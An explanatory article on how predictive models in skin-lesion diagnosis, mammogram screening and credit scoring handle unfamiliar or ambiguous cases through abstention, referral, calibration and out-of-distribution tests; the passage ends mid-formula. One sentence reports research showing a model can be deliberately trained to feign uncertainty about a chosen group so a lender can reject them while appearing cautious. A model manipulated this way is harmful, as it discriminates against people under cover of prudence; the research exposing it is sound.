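# When a case falls outside a model's competence: abstention and referral in dermatology, radiology and credit scoring

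## How a model can be asked about a case it was not built for

Abstention and referral are two ways of handling a case that a predictive model is not fit to judge. A model abstains when it returns no answer, and refers a case when it passes it to a person to decide. Both now matter in practice in medicine and lending, where models trained on past cases assess photographs of moles, mammograms and loan applicants' credit records. Some new cases are quite unlike the past ones, but a typical model still returns answers for many of them, and those answers look like any others.

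### What the three systems do

A skin-lesion classifier takes in photographs and returns the name of a condition. The National Health Service (NHS) uses one called DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics. Clinical staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone, usually through a dermatoscope, a lit magnifying lens that clips on to the phone. According to Skin Analytics' *Instructions for Use* (2026), the software checks that the picture shows skin, then that it is neither too dark nor too blurred, and then assigns a label from a closed list: melanoma, two other skin cancers, three early or borderline conditions, and a handful of benign growths. If a lesion fits several labels, DERM returns the most dangerous. According to NICE, the body that advises the NHS on treatments and devices, a case labelled as cancer or pre-cancer goes to a dermatologist, who reviews it remotely. A patient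 whose lesion is labelled benign is discharged from the urgent cancer pathway with advice on what to watch for, and a hospital may allow this without a clinician reviewing the case.

Software that reads mammograms often returns a score. The product tested in Switzerland in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) scores each examination from 0 to 100, with higher scores where cancer seems more likely. How the score is used depends on the screening programme. In the Swedish MASAI trial, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), the score determined how many radiologists read the images, and the software also marked suspicious spots for them. Examinations scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two, according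 to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes a product used in Aberdeen that recommends whether to recall the woman for more tests. When it recommended recall and the routine human reading had not, clinicians looked again and found 11 more cancers. People still made the final decision in both the Swedish trial and Aberdeen.

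A credit score uses records of past borrowing. The CFPB's *What is a credit score?*, a guide from the American consumer-finance regulator, defines it as a prediction of credit behaviour, such as how likely a person is to repay a loan on time. In the best-known American score, from the company FICO, payment history makes up 35%, total debt 30%, length of credit history 15%, and new credit and the mix of loan types 10% each, according to a CFPB classroom poster. Most scores fall between 300 and 850. The lender receives the score and the main reasons for it, as FICO explains, and then decides whether to lend and on what terms. No single minimum score applies to all lenders. To build such a score, developers compare two snapshots of the same people's credit reports, dated January 2010 and January 2012 in an example from Good Morning America. They see who went bankrupt or fell behind in between,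 and search the earlier reports for patterns that preceded those problems.

### Familiar, ambiguous and unfamiliar cases

Every such model has a training support, the range of cases well represented in its training data. This range can be much narrower than the size of the dataset suggests. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) lists the contents of several collections of skin images. The HAM collection has 10,015 images, of which 6,705 show ordinary moles and 115 show dermatofibroma, a harmless firm nodule. The VIE collection has 4,331 images of moles, 34 of melanomas and no others. A network trained only on VIE would have no support for basal cell carcinoma, the most common skin cancer.

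Diseases that are individually rare can together make up a large share of cases. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) used 14,427 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii, in which 26 conditions had at least 100 cases each. Those 26 accounted for around 80% of cases in the collection the sample came from. Another 199 conditions were rarer, some with only a single case. A classifier limited to the common conditions would therefore not cover the correct diagnosis in about one case in five, at least among patients like these.

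A prediction can also be uncertain when the case lies well inside the support of the training data. An ambiguous case is of a familiar kind, but the available evidence does not settle the answer. For example, the training data may contain many moles that look somewhere between harmless and malignant, and dermatologists disagree about them too. An unfamiliar case lies outside the support, and the technical literature calls it "out-of-distribution". *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) connects this distinction to two sources of uncertainty: randomness in the outcome itself, which more training data cannot remove, and lack of knowledge, which more data can reduce. If a disease is missing from the training data, adding a thousand photographs of it would make it familiar. The next borderline mole would still be ambiguous after a thousand more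 photographs of such moles, although a biopsy may settle the diagnosis.

Their survey illustrates the difference with a plot. Training cases form two clouds of points, one for each class, and the model draws a line between the clouds. Ambiguous cases fall close to the line. Unfamiliar cases fall far from both clouds, and may well also fall far from the line, on one class's side. A model that measures doubt by distance from the line would then assign them little doubt.

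### Ways of being unfamiliar

In the simplest kind of unfamiliar case, the patient has a disease that is not on the model's list. Skin Analytics warns that DERM does not screen for rare malignant lesions such as Merkel cell carcinoma, an aggressive skin cancer. The two image checks don't protect against this, because a photograph of a Merkel cell carcinoma can still be a sharp, well-lit photograph of skin.

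A patient may have a listed disease but come from a different population than the one the model was built for. The company evaluated DERM mostly on Fitzpatrick skin types I to IV, the four lightest on a six-step scale of skin colour, so it tells users to take care with types V and VI. The company also excludes patients under 18.

New equipment can also take a case outside what a model was built for, even if the patients stay the same. An executive of the software's manufacturer said the program used in the Swiss study was trained mostly on images from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Images from Philips machines got a median score of 3, compared with 10 for Siemens and 8 for GE, and the gap persisted after Blum and colleagues adjusted for age, breast density and other differences between the women. They then simulated using a single cut-off of 23 for all machines. The software would have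 failed to flag 12 of the 33 cancers found by screening on Philips machines, compared with 4 of 82 on the other two makes. No one could have told from a single low score on a Philips image that the machine had lowered it.

The error can also go in the opposite direction, and can occur between two scanner models from the same manufacturer. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found that Google's mammography system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one.

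Unusable inputs are the easiest kind to catch, because software can check for many of them before the model runs. DERM returns an error message for a dark or blurred picture. In Aberdeen, the mammography software did not read 1,260 examinations, about one in ten, because they fell outside its intended use. A system's intended use is the patients, inputs and purpose for which its manufacturer has declared it fit. The equivalent in lending is the thin file, a credit record with too little history to support a reliable score.

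Finally, the world can change while the format of the records stays the same. During the pandemic the US government paused student loan repayment, which raised the credit scores of borrowers who had been behind. The number of borrowers with scores below 620 fell by more than 4 million between 2019 and 2024, according to an Oxford Economics analysis cited by CBS News. In March 2025 the New York Fed estimated that more than nine million student borrowers would see their scores drop significantly once overdue balances reappeared on their credit reports. In the first quarter of that year, 2.2 million newly delinquent borrowers lost more than 100 points, according to Fox Business' *Student loan delinquencies tank credit scores for millions of borrowers*.

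During the pause in student loan payments, every individual credit file could have looked normal. A borrower with no late payments in 2022 looked the same as one with no late payments in 2018, though the 2022 borrower may have had no student loan payments to miss. A score built on the older link between late payments and later default could not detect this difference. Scans also change over time. When Kelly and colleagues ran Google's system at two London screening services in 2023 with a cut-off based on 2016 data, it recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The team had to reset the cut-off after about two weeks.

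### Why an unknown disease gets a known name

Take a classifier with three labels: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and benign mole. The last layer of the network produces a raw score z for each label, which can be any number, positive or negative. A formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)]

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the three results sum to one. Now suppose someone submits a photograph of a Merkel cell carcinoma. The network has no output for that disease, so it scores the image on whatever colours, edges and textures helped it separate the three labels during training. Suppose the scores are 1, 3 and 0.

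| Label | Raw score z | exp(z) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 1 | 2.72 | 11% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 3 | 20.09 | 84% |
| Benign mole | 0 | 1.00 | 4% |
| Total | | 23.80 | 100% (after rounding) |

The classifier assigns basal cell carcinoma a probability of 84%. Because it has no "none of these" option, it divides the full 100% among three answers, all of them wrong.

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Subtracting 6 from each score gives −5, −3 and −6, but basal cell carcinoma still comes out at 84%, because every exponential shrinks by the same factor and that factor cancels in the division. The percentages are therefore the same even when all three scores are low, which might have indicated a poor match with everything on the list.

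Other designs keep the overall level of the scores. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant diseases, compares softmax with a network that has a separate yes-or-no output for each class. Each output turns its raw score into a probability independently of the others, as 1 / [1 + exp(−z)]. Scores of −5, −3 and −6 would then give 0.7%, 4.7% and 0.2%, which can be read as "none of these". But the yes-or-no outputs were also trained on familiar cases, and a strange image can still produce a high probability for one of the classes.

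Softmax also does not force the top probability to be high. Three equal scores give 33% each, which would warn a user. Whether an unfamiliar image produces equal or lopsided scores depends on what the network has learned. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of tests on medical images, includes a classifier of surgical instruments. Its mean probability for the label "Grasper" was 79.07% when it gave that label to familiar images and 94.04% when it gave it to images from an unfamiliar collection. The unfamiliar images were close to the graspers in the network's internal representation, and the label had become a sort of catch-all for instruments that fitted no other label.

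Commercial products apply further rules to the raw probabilities. DERM sets a threshold for each condition and prioritises the more severe ones, which happens to help with some diseases it was not built to recognise. If it labels a Merkel cell carcinoma "squamous cell carcinoma", the patient still reaches a dermatologist, but if it labels the tumour "benign", the patient may be sent home.

### What calibration promises

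A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the cases to which it gives 80% turn out as predicted. *Multimodal Skin Lesion Classification with Swin Transformer and Clinical Metadata Fusion* (2026) checks this in the usual way, by sorting predictions into 15 bins by confidence and comparing the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers there. To improve the match, it uses temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by one fixed number, about 2.5 in this study, before softmax. Dividing the scores of 1, 3 and 0 above by 2.5 would lower the probability of basal cell carcinoma from 84% to 57%, but it would remain the top label and would still be wrong.

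A developer chooses the divisor, and checks the result, on cases whose right answers are on the list. Calibration is an average over those cases, so it doesn't show whether the model's confidence is reliable on other kinds of case. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to its diagnoses of 1,000 familiar lesions and gets 900 right, so that it is perfectly calibrated on them. Then 50 patients arrive with diseases that are not on the list. The model gives each of them 90% as well, and is wrong every time because it can only choose from the list. Accuracy across all 1,050 cases falls to 86%, and an auditor might attribute the drop to chance or a slightly worse camera, even though the model's stated confidence was meaningless for those 50 patients.

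Correcting the probabilities after training has a further limit, which *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) analyzes for models that answer only when their confidence is high enough. These models need to rank doubtful cases below safe ones, and simple recalibration does not repair a bad ranking. If unfamiliar lesions have the highest confidence scores, lowering every score leaves them near the top.

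### Finding out afterwards

In medicine, later evidence from the patient often reveals a model's mistakes. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, which covers DERM's first three months at a hospital department in North West England, compared the software's labels with histopathology, the examination of removed tissue under a microscope. The software's sensitivity, the share of true cases it caught, was 95.3%, against 88.5% for the dermatologists. For mammograms, the check is follow-up. Gommers and colleagues counted interval cancers, those that come to light between screening rounds, and found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. These checks are slow and incomplete. Patients whose lesions look benign often have no biopsy, and de Vries and colleagues published before they had three years of follow-up on the women in Aberdeen.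 Still, a missed cancer tends to be discovered, whereas a lender never sees how a rejected applicant would have repaid.

There are five main views on what should happen when a case may fall outside a model's competence. The first three listed below correspond to lines of research that Ruggieri and Pugnana survey, and the other two come more from clinics, lenders and regulators.

- The model's own confidence should decide, so that it answers when its top probability is high enough and abstains otherwise.
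- A separate test should look for unfamiliar cases, since a probability shared out among known labels was never a measure of familiarity.
- Referral should depend on who receives the case, and a model should defer only where that person is likely to do better.
- Manufacturers and lenders should fix the limits in advance, by rules on which patients, machines or credit files the model may assess at all.
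- Abstention can be avoided, either because a person reviews every case anyway or because a broader model can take on what a narrow one cannot.

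## The view that the model's own confidence should decide

A skin-lesion classifier already produces a probability for every label on its list, and a credit model produces a probability of default. Selective prediction uses these probabilities to decide which cases the model should answer. The developer sets a confidence threshold, and cases that fall below it go to a person or to a slower model that needs more information. Pugnana's *Topics in Selective Prediction* compares this to a banker who is unsure about a loan application and asks for more documents before deciding.

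The argument for relying on the model's own confidence is strongest for ambiguous cases. A borderline mole looks like many moles in the training data, so a test for unfamiliar images would not flag it, and neither would a rule about the patient's age or the type of camera. But a good classifier splits its probability on such a mole, perhaps 55% to 45%, and the split is a reasonable guide to how often the answer will be wrong. If errors cluster in cases like these, a model that abstains on a small share of cases can avoid a much larger share of its mistakes. The method also works with models that hospitals and lenders already own, and there is a theory for choosing the threshold.

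### Setting the threshold from costs

The theory goes back to C. K. Chow, who worked on it in 1957 for machines that read printed characters and returned to it in 1970. Chow's rule is to take the action with the lowest expected loss, counting "do not answer" as one of the actions.

Suppose a lesion is either cancer or benign, and a hospital assigns a loss of 100 to a missed cancer, 5 to a needless referral and 2 to a dermatologist's review, in whatever unit it uses to compare harms. Let p be the probability of cancer. The answer "benign" is wrong with probability p, so its expected loss is 100p. The answer "malignant" is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is 5(1 − p). The loss from a review is 2 whatever p is, assuming this figure already allows for the dermatologist's own mistakes.

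Answering "benign" therefore has a lower expected loss than a review when 100p < 2, which means p is below 2%, and answering "malignant" does when 5(1 − p) < 2, which means p is above 60%. Between 2% and 60%, the model should defer.

| Probability of cancer | Cost of "benign" | Cost of "malignant" | Cost of review | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 4.95 | 2 | Answer "benign" |
| 10% | 10 | 4.50 | 2 | Defer |
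| 50% | 50 | 2.50 | 2 | Defer |
| 80% | 80 | 1.00 | 2 | Answer "malignant" |

The two thresholds are asymmetric because a missed cancer counts as twenty times as bad as a needless referral. A lesion with a 10% probability of cancer should therefore go to the dermatologist, even though it is 90% likely to be benign. A single cut-off on the top probability is right only when all mistakes are equally bad. In that case, if a mistake has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of a, the model should answer when its top probability is at least 1 − a.

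The cost of a review also matters. Without the option to defer, the hospital would switch from "benign" to "malignant" at a cancer probability of about 4.8%, where either answer has an expected cost of 4.76. This is the highest expected cost possible when the model always picks the answer with the lower expected cost, so a review that cost more than 4.76 would never be worthwhile.

Chow proved that no other rule has a lower expected loss, but the proof assumes that p is the true probability, and a real model has only an estimate. If a model assigns a 1% probability of cancer to each lesion in a group where 20% are cancers, each answer of "benign" has an expected loss of 20, ten times the loss from a review. Someone also has to decide how large a loss to assign to a missed cancer. Ruggieri and Pugnana point out that even the loss from abstaining is hard to set and depends heavily on the context.

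### Coverage and selective risk

Instead of assigning a numerical value to each harm, developers can use coverage, the share of cases that the model answers, and selective risk, the error rate among those cases.

Suppose a classifier assesses 1,000 lesions and gets 100 wrong, so its selective risk at full coverage is 10%. The developer then withholds the 200 lesions with the lowest model confidence, which include 60 of the errors. The model now answers 800 cases and gets 40 wrong, so coverage is 80% and selective risk is 5%. Withholding 200 lesions at random would have removed about 20 errors and left the risk at about 10%.

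Repeating this calculation at every possible threshold gives a risk-coverage curve, which shows the model's error rate at each level of coverage. The error rate falls as the model answers fewer cases if its confidence is informative, and stays flat if confidence is unrelated to correctness. It can also rise as coverage falls, when the model makes most of its mistakes on the cases where its confidence is highest.

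A hospital can use the curve to cap the selective risk and let the model answer as many cases as the cap allows, or it can start from the number of lesions its dermatologists have time to review and accept the risk that follows. For 80% coverage, the developer finds the confidence score that 20% of cases fall below. These should normally be cases the model did not train on, because its confidence on training data can be misleading.

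A low selective risk describes only the cases the model answers. In the example, the model was wrong on 60 of the 200 withheld lesions, or 30%, and someone still has to diagnose all 200.

Researchers have proposed many ways of scoring confidence besides taking the highest softmax probability. Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024) compared 18 methods on 44 datasets and found that none was clearly best overall. The best choice depended on what the user wanted, such as a low error rate or coverage close to the target.

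### What the statistical guarantees cover

A selective risk of 5% on past cases might partly be luck, so theorists have tried to derive guarantees for future cases. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener (2010) studied an idealized situation in which one of the rules available to the model classifies every case correctly, and the developer must find out which. Suppose every skin cancer were wider than some fixed diameter and every benign lesion narrower. If the widest benign lesion in the training data measures 5 mm and the narrowest cancer measures 7 mm, the true cut-off must lie between the two. A model that abstains between 5 mm and 7 mm and answers everywhere else will never be wrong. More training data narrows the gap, so the model can answer more cases. In practice, benign and cancerous lesions overlap in diameter, so no cut-off separates them perfectly.

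Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) gave a guarantee that does not need a perfect rule. Their procedure takes an existing classifier and confidence score. The developer sets a maximum selective risk and a maximum chance of exceeding it, say 5%. The procedure then tries different thresholds on a set of calibration cases, which have known answers and were not used in training. For each threshold it calculates an upper limit on the true selective risk, allowing for chance, and it looks for the threshold that gives the most coverage while keeping that limit within the target.

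In the lesion example, 40 errors in 800 answered cases is a rate of 5%, but the upper limit would be about 6.5%. With 4 errors in 80 cases, the rate is still 5% but the limit rises to about 11%. Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that one will meet the target by luck, so the procedure has to widen these limits a little further. The procedure does not improve the confidence score itself, so a model with a poor score can meet a strict target only by answering very few cases.

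The guarantee assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. Like calibration, it therefore does not extend to diseases missing from the model's list, on which confidence can stay high. If such diseases made up one in ten of the lesions that the model answered at another clinic, a selective risk of 5% would rise to 14.5%, because the model would get all of them wrong. The guarantee also applies only to the average over everyone the model answers, so the risk can be much higher than 5% in a small group of patients.

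Conformal prediction offers a different guarantee under essentially the same assumption. It returns a set of labels for each case, and the set includes the correct label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. For every calibration case, the developer subtracts the probability that the model gave to the correct label from 1, so a lower probability produces a higher score. The developer then finds the value q that about 90% of these scores do not exceed. For a new case, the set includes every label whose score, calculated the same way, is at most q. If q is 0.7, those are the labels with a probability of at least 30%. A lesion with 84% for basal cell carcinoma gets only that label, whereas one with 50% for melanoma and 45% for a benign mole gets both. A hospital could act on the single labels and send the other lesions to a dermatologist.

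The 90% applies to all the sets together, so sets with a single label can be wrong more than 10% of the time. Suppose 500 of 1,000 lesions get a single label. The guarantee permits about 100 sets that leave out the right answer, and if all 100 have a single label, one in five of the single labels the hospital acts on is wrong. In a clinic where 2% of lesions are cancers, the guarantee would also permit a system that missed every cancer. Some versions deal with this by calibrating each class separately, but their sets still cannot include a disease that is not on the model's list.

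### Reading mammograms only when certain

Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands tested this view on breast screening in a 2025 study in *Radiology*. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation*, an account from the Radiological Society of North America, describes the design. The team used 41,469 past examinations of 15,522 women in Utrecht from 2003 to 2018. Screening had detected 332 cancers, and another 34 were found between screening rounds. The researchers divided the women into two equal groups, chose their thresholds on one and tested the strategy on the other.

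For each examination, the AI system produced a probability of malignancy and a measure of how uncertain that probability was. When the uncertainty was low, the examination counted as normal if the probability was below a cut-off, and the woman counted as recalled if it was above. Two radiologists read all the other examinations, as in ordinary Dutch screening.

Verboom explained that the probability alone is not always a good guide to certainty, because deep neural networks tend to be overconfident. The team therefore compared several measures of uncertainty. The one that worked was the entropy of the mean malignancy score of the most suspicious region in the images. For a probability p, entropy is

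H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy reaches its maximum of 1 when p is 50%. It falls to 0.47 when p is 10% or 90%, and to 0.14 when p is 2% or 98%. So low entropy means the most suspicious region looks either clearly harmless or clearly malignant.

| | Hybrid strategy | Two radiologists for every examination |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls per 1,000 examinations | 23.6 | 23.9 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 examinations | 6.6 | 6.7 |
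| Radiologists' reading workload | 61.9% | 100% |

The AI system handled alone the 38% of examinations on which it was certain. Cancer was about as common among these (9.8 per 1,000) as among the uncertain ones (8.6 per 1,000). The system's AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen case with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without, was 0.96 when it was certain and 0.87 when it was not. The entropy measure therefore did pick out the examinations on which the system was more reliable.

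The result is encouraging, but it does not rule out a small loss. On the examinations it was certain about, the system's sensitivity was 85.4%, against 88.9% for double reading. The overall difference of 0.1 cancers per 1,000 is about two cancers in the roughly 20,700 test examinations, too few to tell a slight decline from no change. The women in the calibration and test groups also came from the same region and years, so the main assumption of selective prediction was true by design. The study does not show how well the thresholds would work on a new make of machine.

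It is also unclear how much time radiologists would save, since the examinations left to them may take longer to read. Verboom called for further research on this, preferably a prospective trial. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result, so they would benefit less from automation. The system would also have made 19% of the recall decisions without a radiologist, although most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. Verboom suggested that radiologists could check those recalls too.

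*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) confirms that the choice of uncertainty measure matters a good deal. The study used a network that traces blood vessels in photographs of the retina, and deferred individual pixels to a person. The best combination of measure and threshold cut the error rate among accepted pixels by about 80% while deferring 25% of all pixels. That measure was the disagreement between the network's results on six flipped and rotated copies of each photograph, which should all show the same vessels. It separated wrong pixels from right ones with an AUC of 0.881. A common alternative, which runs the network 30 times with random parts switched off, reached 0.722 and took three times as long. Maganti concedes, however, that asking a clinician to review scattered pixels could be impractical.

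### Ranking borrowers

In lending, the error rate is the wrong thing to minimize, because most borrowers repay. In the public dataset Give Me Some Credit, only 6.7% of borrowers ran into financial distress within two years. A model that predicted no distress for anyone would be 93.3% accurate but useless to a lender. To decide whom to accept and what to charge, a lender needs the model to rank borrowers correctly by risk. The AUC measures this ranking. In lending, it is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repays.

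Abstaining on the cases where a model has the lowest ordinary confidence can worsen its ranking of borrowers by risk. The model's confidence is the probability of the likelier outcome. If three borrowers have default probabilities of 2%, 10% and 45%, its confidence is 98%, 90% and 55%, so it abstains first on the borrower at 45%. Where few borrowers have a default probability above 50%, the least confident predictions are mostly for the riskiest people. Without them the model looks more accurate because nearly everyone left repays, but the remaining defaulters are harder to rank because they look most like good borrowers.

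On the Give Me Some Credit data, a confidence-based method's accuracy on the answered cases rose from 94.2% to 98.1% as the target coverage fell from 99% to 75%, according to Pugnana. *AUC-based Selective Classification* (Pugnana and Ruggieri, 2022) reports that the method's AUC fell from 0.859 to 0.734 over the same range, and proposes abstaining instead on a band of scores in the middle of the ranking.

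Their reasoning starts from the definition of the AUC, which is the share of all defaulter-repayer pairs in which the defaulter has the higher risk score. Suppose the AUC is 0.87. A defaulter who scores higher than only 60% of repayers lowers it, and so does a repayer who scores lower than only 60% of defaulters. In a band of scores in the middle of the ranking, a borrower would lower the AUC in either case, so the lender can improve the ranking of the others by withholding people in that band without knowing who will default. The method estimates the ends of the band from past borrowers, finds its midpoint, and withholds scores on either side of that point until coverage reaches the target.

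The table gives the AUC among answered cases on four datasets of loan or credit-card records. In each pair, the first figure is for a target coverage of 99% and the second is for 75%.

| Collection | Share of borrowers in default or distress | Selecting by confidence | Selecting for AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 6.7% | 0.861 → 0.738 | 0.868 → 0.904 |
| CSDS1, anonymized loans | 14.4% | 0.675 → 0.613 | 0.686 → 0.706 |
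| UCI credit cards | 22.1% | 0.772 → 0.695 | 0.772 → 0.809 |
| Lending Club, an online lender | 22.5% | 0.984 → 0.990 | 0.983 → 0.992 |

On the first three collections, abstaining by confidence made the ranking worse and abstaining on the middle band made it better. On Lending Club, the model already ranked borrowers almost perfectly, so there was little to gain. With a target coverage of 75%, the band method answered 88.6% of the Lending Club cases, and all the other methods missed the target too. The test loans were more recent than the training loans, so a change in the borrowers or the loans over time could explain the misses, although the experiment did not isolate the cause.

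The better ranking comes with lower accuracy than the confidence-based methods achieved. A lender that aims for 75% coverage also gets no score for about a quarter of its applicants.

One way round this is to show every score and label the doubtful ones. Pugnana and Ruggieri, in *A Model-Agnostic Heuristics for Selective Classification*, suggest ratings such as high, average and low confidence. A lender could derive them by running the method at several levels of coverage. An applicant whose score is withheld even at 99% coverage would get the lowest rating, and one whose score is withheld only at 75% would get a middling one. According to Pugnana, LSP, a deployed system for the leasing industry, uses the AUC method to attach uncertainty ratings to its scores. Cianci, Goglia and colleagues (2023) describe LSP in *Applied Data Science for Leasing Score Prediction*. A rating only helps if the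 reader treats doubtful scores differently from reliable ones.

### What keeps real models from the ideal

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures selective prediction against an ideal model that has the same overall accuracy as the real one but is more confident in every correct answer than in any wrong one. In the earlier example of 1,000 lesions and 100 errors, the ideal model would make no errors at 80% coverage, because all 100 would be among the 200 withheld cases. The real model had a selective risk of 5%, so the gap was five percentage points. At 95% coverage, even the ideal model would make 50 errors, because it has to answer 950 cases and only 900 of its answers are right.

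They prove that the gap is no larger than the sum of five terms:

- noise in the cases themselves, since even the best possible model will sometimes be wrong about an ambiguous mole;
- a model too simple to capture the patterns in the data;
- ranking errors, where confidence is higher on some wrong answers than on some right ones;
- chance variation in small samples, which halves when the number of test cases quadruples;
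- a remainder for imperfect training and for changes in the kind of case the model meets.

Developers can reduce most of these. A larger model can help with the second, and more test cases with the fourth. Ranking errors are harder to reduce, because temperature scaling has little effect on them. It cannot change the order of cases when there are two labels, and although it can swap some cases when there are more, the effect is small. In experiments with three image networks, it made the stated probabilities more accurate but left the gap largely unchanged. Maganti also found that it did not improve the choice of which retinal pixels to defer.

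Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks reduced the gap the most. Networks that start from different random settings tend to disagree on doubtful images, and averaging lowers the confidence on those images relative to the rest. Rabanser and Papernot also describe training a second model to predict when the first will be wrong, as a check for remaining ranking errors. If the second model predicts errors better than the first model's own confidence does, a better score can still improve the ranking.

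Their analysis counts all mistakes equally, so it does not yet cover a clinic where a missed cancer is twenty times as bad as a needless referral. It also assumes that nobody has manipulated the confidence score. Rabanser showed that a developer can deliberately train a model to be uncertain about a chosen group while it stays accurate overall, which could let a lender turn away people in that group while claiming to be cautious.

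The remainder term is the most troubling for unfamiliar cases. Rabanser and Papernot tested networks on increasingly corrupted photographs and on tissue images from a hospital system that had supplied none of the training data. The gap widened as the images departed further from the training data, and abstaining no longer left the model with the easy cases. They concluded that anyone who deploys selective prediction should combine it with a ranking that stays reliable under such changes, or with a separate way to detect them.

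## The view that a separate test should look for unfamiliar cases

A classifier's confidence comes from comparing how well the labels on its list fit a case, and even the best fit may be poor. Supporters of a separate test therefore want a second calculation to check whether the photograph, scan or loan application resembles the training data. Cases that fail this check would go to a person, however confident the classifier is.

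A separate test can stop an unfamiliar lesion without also stopping familiar ones, which a stricter confidence threshold cannot always do. If a model gives an unfamiliar lesion 95% confidence and a borderline mole 55%, any threshold high enough to stop the first will also stop the second, along with the familiar lesions in between. A hospital can often add a separate test to a model it already uses without changing the model. The developer does have to define resemblance, and the main methods differ in how they define it.

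### How the tests measure unfamiliarity

The usual baseline for detecting unfamiliar cases is the top softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed for this purpose in 2017. Selective prediction uses the same number, but here a low value counts as a sign that the case is unfamiliar. The method works to the extent that the model is less confident on unfamiliar cases.

Mahalanobis distance uses information from an earlier stage of the network. Before the last layer assigns scores to labels, the network condenses each image into a list of numbers, its features. The familiar images of one class form a cloud in the space of these features. If a new image has features f, its distance from a cloud with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ is

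D = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

The covariance matrix records how widely each feature varies among familiar images and which features rise and fall together. Its inverse gives more weight to deviations in directions where familiar images hardly vary. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 4 and 1. An image 4 units above the mean on the first feature has a distance of 1, which is ordinary, but one 4 units above the mean on the second has a distance of 4, which is very unusual. The test calculates the distance to each class and keeps the smallest. It would catch the cases in Ruggieri and Pugnana's plot that fall far from both clouds.

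Energy scores go back to the raw scores z and keep the overall level that softmax discards. For three labels,

E = −log[exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)]

The raw scores of 1, 3 and 0 in the earlier example give an energy of −3.17. Subtracting 6 from each score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but raises the energy to 2.83. Higher energy means a poorer match with everything on the list, so a threshold on energy could separate the two images. But as with separate yes-or-no outputs, a strange image can still get a high score for one label, which gives it a low energy.

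The last approach trains the model on examples of outliers. Outlier exposure adds a term to the training objective that penalizes the model for favouring any label on an outlier, so with three labels it learns to give each a probability of about 33%. Another version adds a "none of these" label and trains the model to use it for outliers. Both need example outliers, and are most useful if those examples resemble the outliers that turn up later.

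Another family of tests uses a network trained to reconstruct familiar images and treats a poor reconstruction as a warning that an image is unfamiliar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) points out that a powerful network can also reconstruct an abnormal image faithfully, in which case the test misses it. The paper instead measures how an image changes as the method gradually adds noise, which requires no reconstruction.

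### Far cases and near cases

How well any of these tests works depends heavily on how much the unfamiliar cases differ from the training data. An abdominal scan sent to a lung-cancer model by a routing error is a far case, which almost any measure of resemblance will detect because the scan shows different organs. A rare rash sent to a model trained on common rashes is a near case and is harder to detect. The photograph has the same kind of skin, lighting and background as the training images and differs only in the disease, which even a dermatologist may find hard to distinguish.

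A test for unfamiliar cases can easily get impressive results on far cases, which look very different from the training data. A clinician, or a simple check of which body part the scan shows, would probably catch these without a special test. Near cases, which resemble the training data, are harder to detect and matter more because the model's answer on them looks plausible.

### Rare skin conditions

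In 2021, Guha Roy and colleagues at Google set out to detect near cases. Their classifier covered the 26 common conditions described earlier, and the 199 rare ones served as outliers. The main difficulty was giving the model some outliers to learn from while still testing it on conditions it had never seen, so they divided the rare conditions, not just the photographs, into three groups.

| | Training | Choosing settings | Final test |
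|---|---|---|---|
| Common conditions | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Cases of common conditions | 8,854 | 1,251 | 1,192 |
| Rare conditions | 68 | 66 | 65 |
| Cases of rare conditions | 1,111 | 1,082 | 937 |

No patient or rare condition appeared in more than one group. Keeping the rare conditions separate makes the test somewhat harder than practice, where the training data would have included some of patients' rare conditions. The team also balanced the groups by skin type and by how dangerous the conditions were if left untreated.

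Their method, hierarchical outlier detection, replaces the single "none of these" label with a separate label for each of the 68 rare training conditions. The classifier then has 94 labels, and the unfamiliarity score is the total probability of the 68 rare ones. Suppose the classifier gives a new lesion a 30% probability of eczema, 10% for the other common conditions combined, and 60% for the rare conditions combined, with no rare condition above 5%. Eczema is the top label, but the unfamiliarity score of 60% is a reason to abstain.

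To make this total meaningful, the training objective has two parts:

L = L_fine + λ L_coarse

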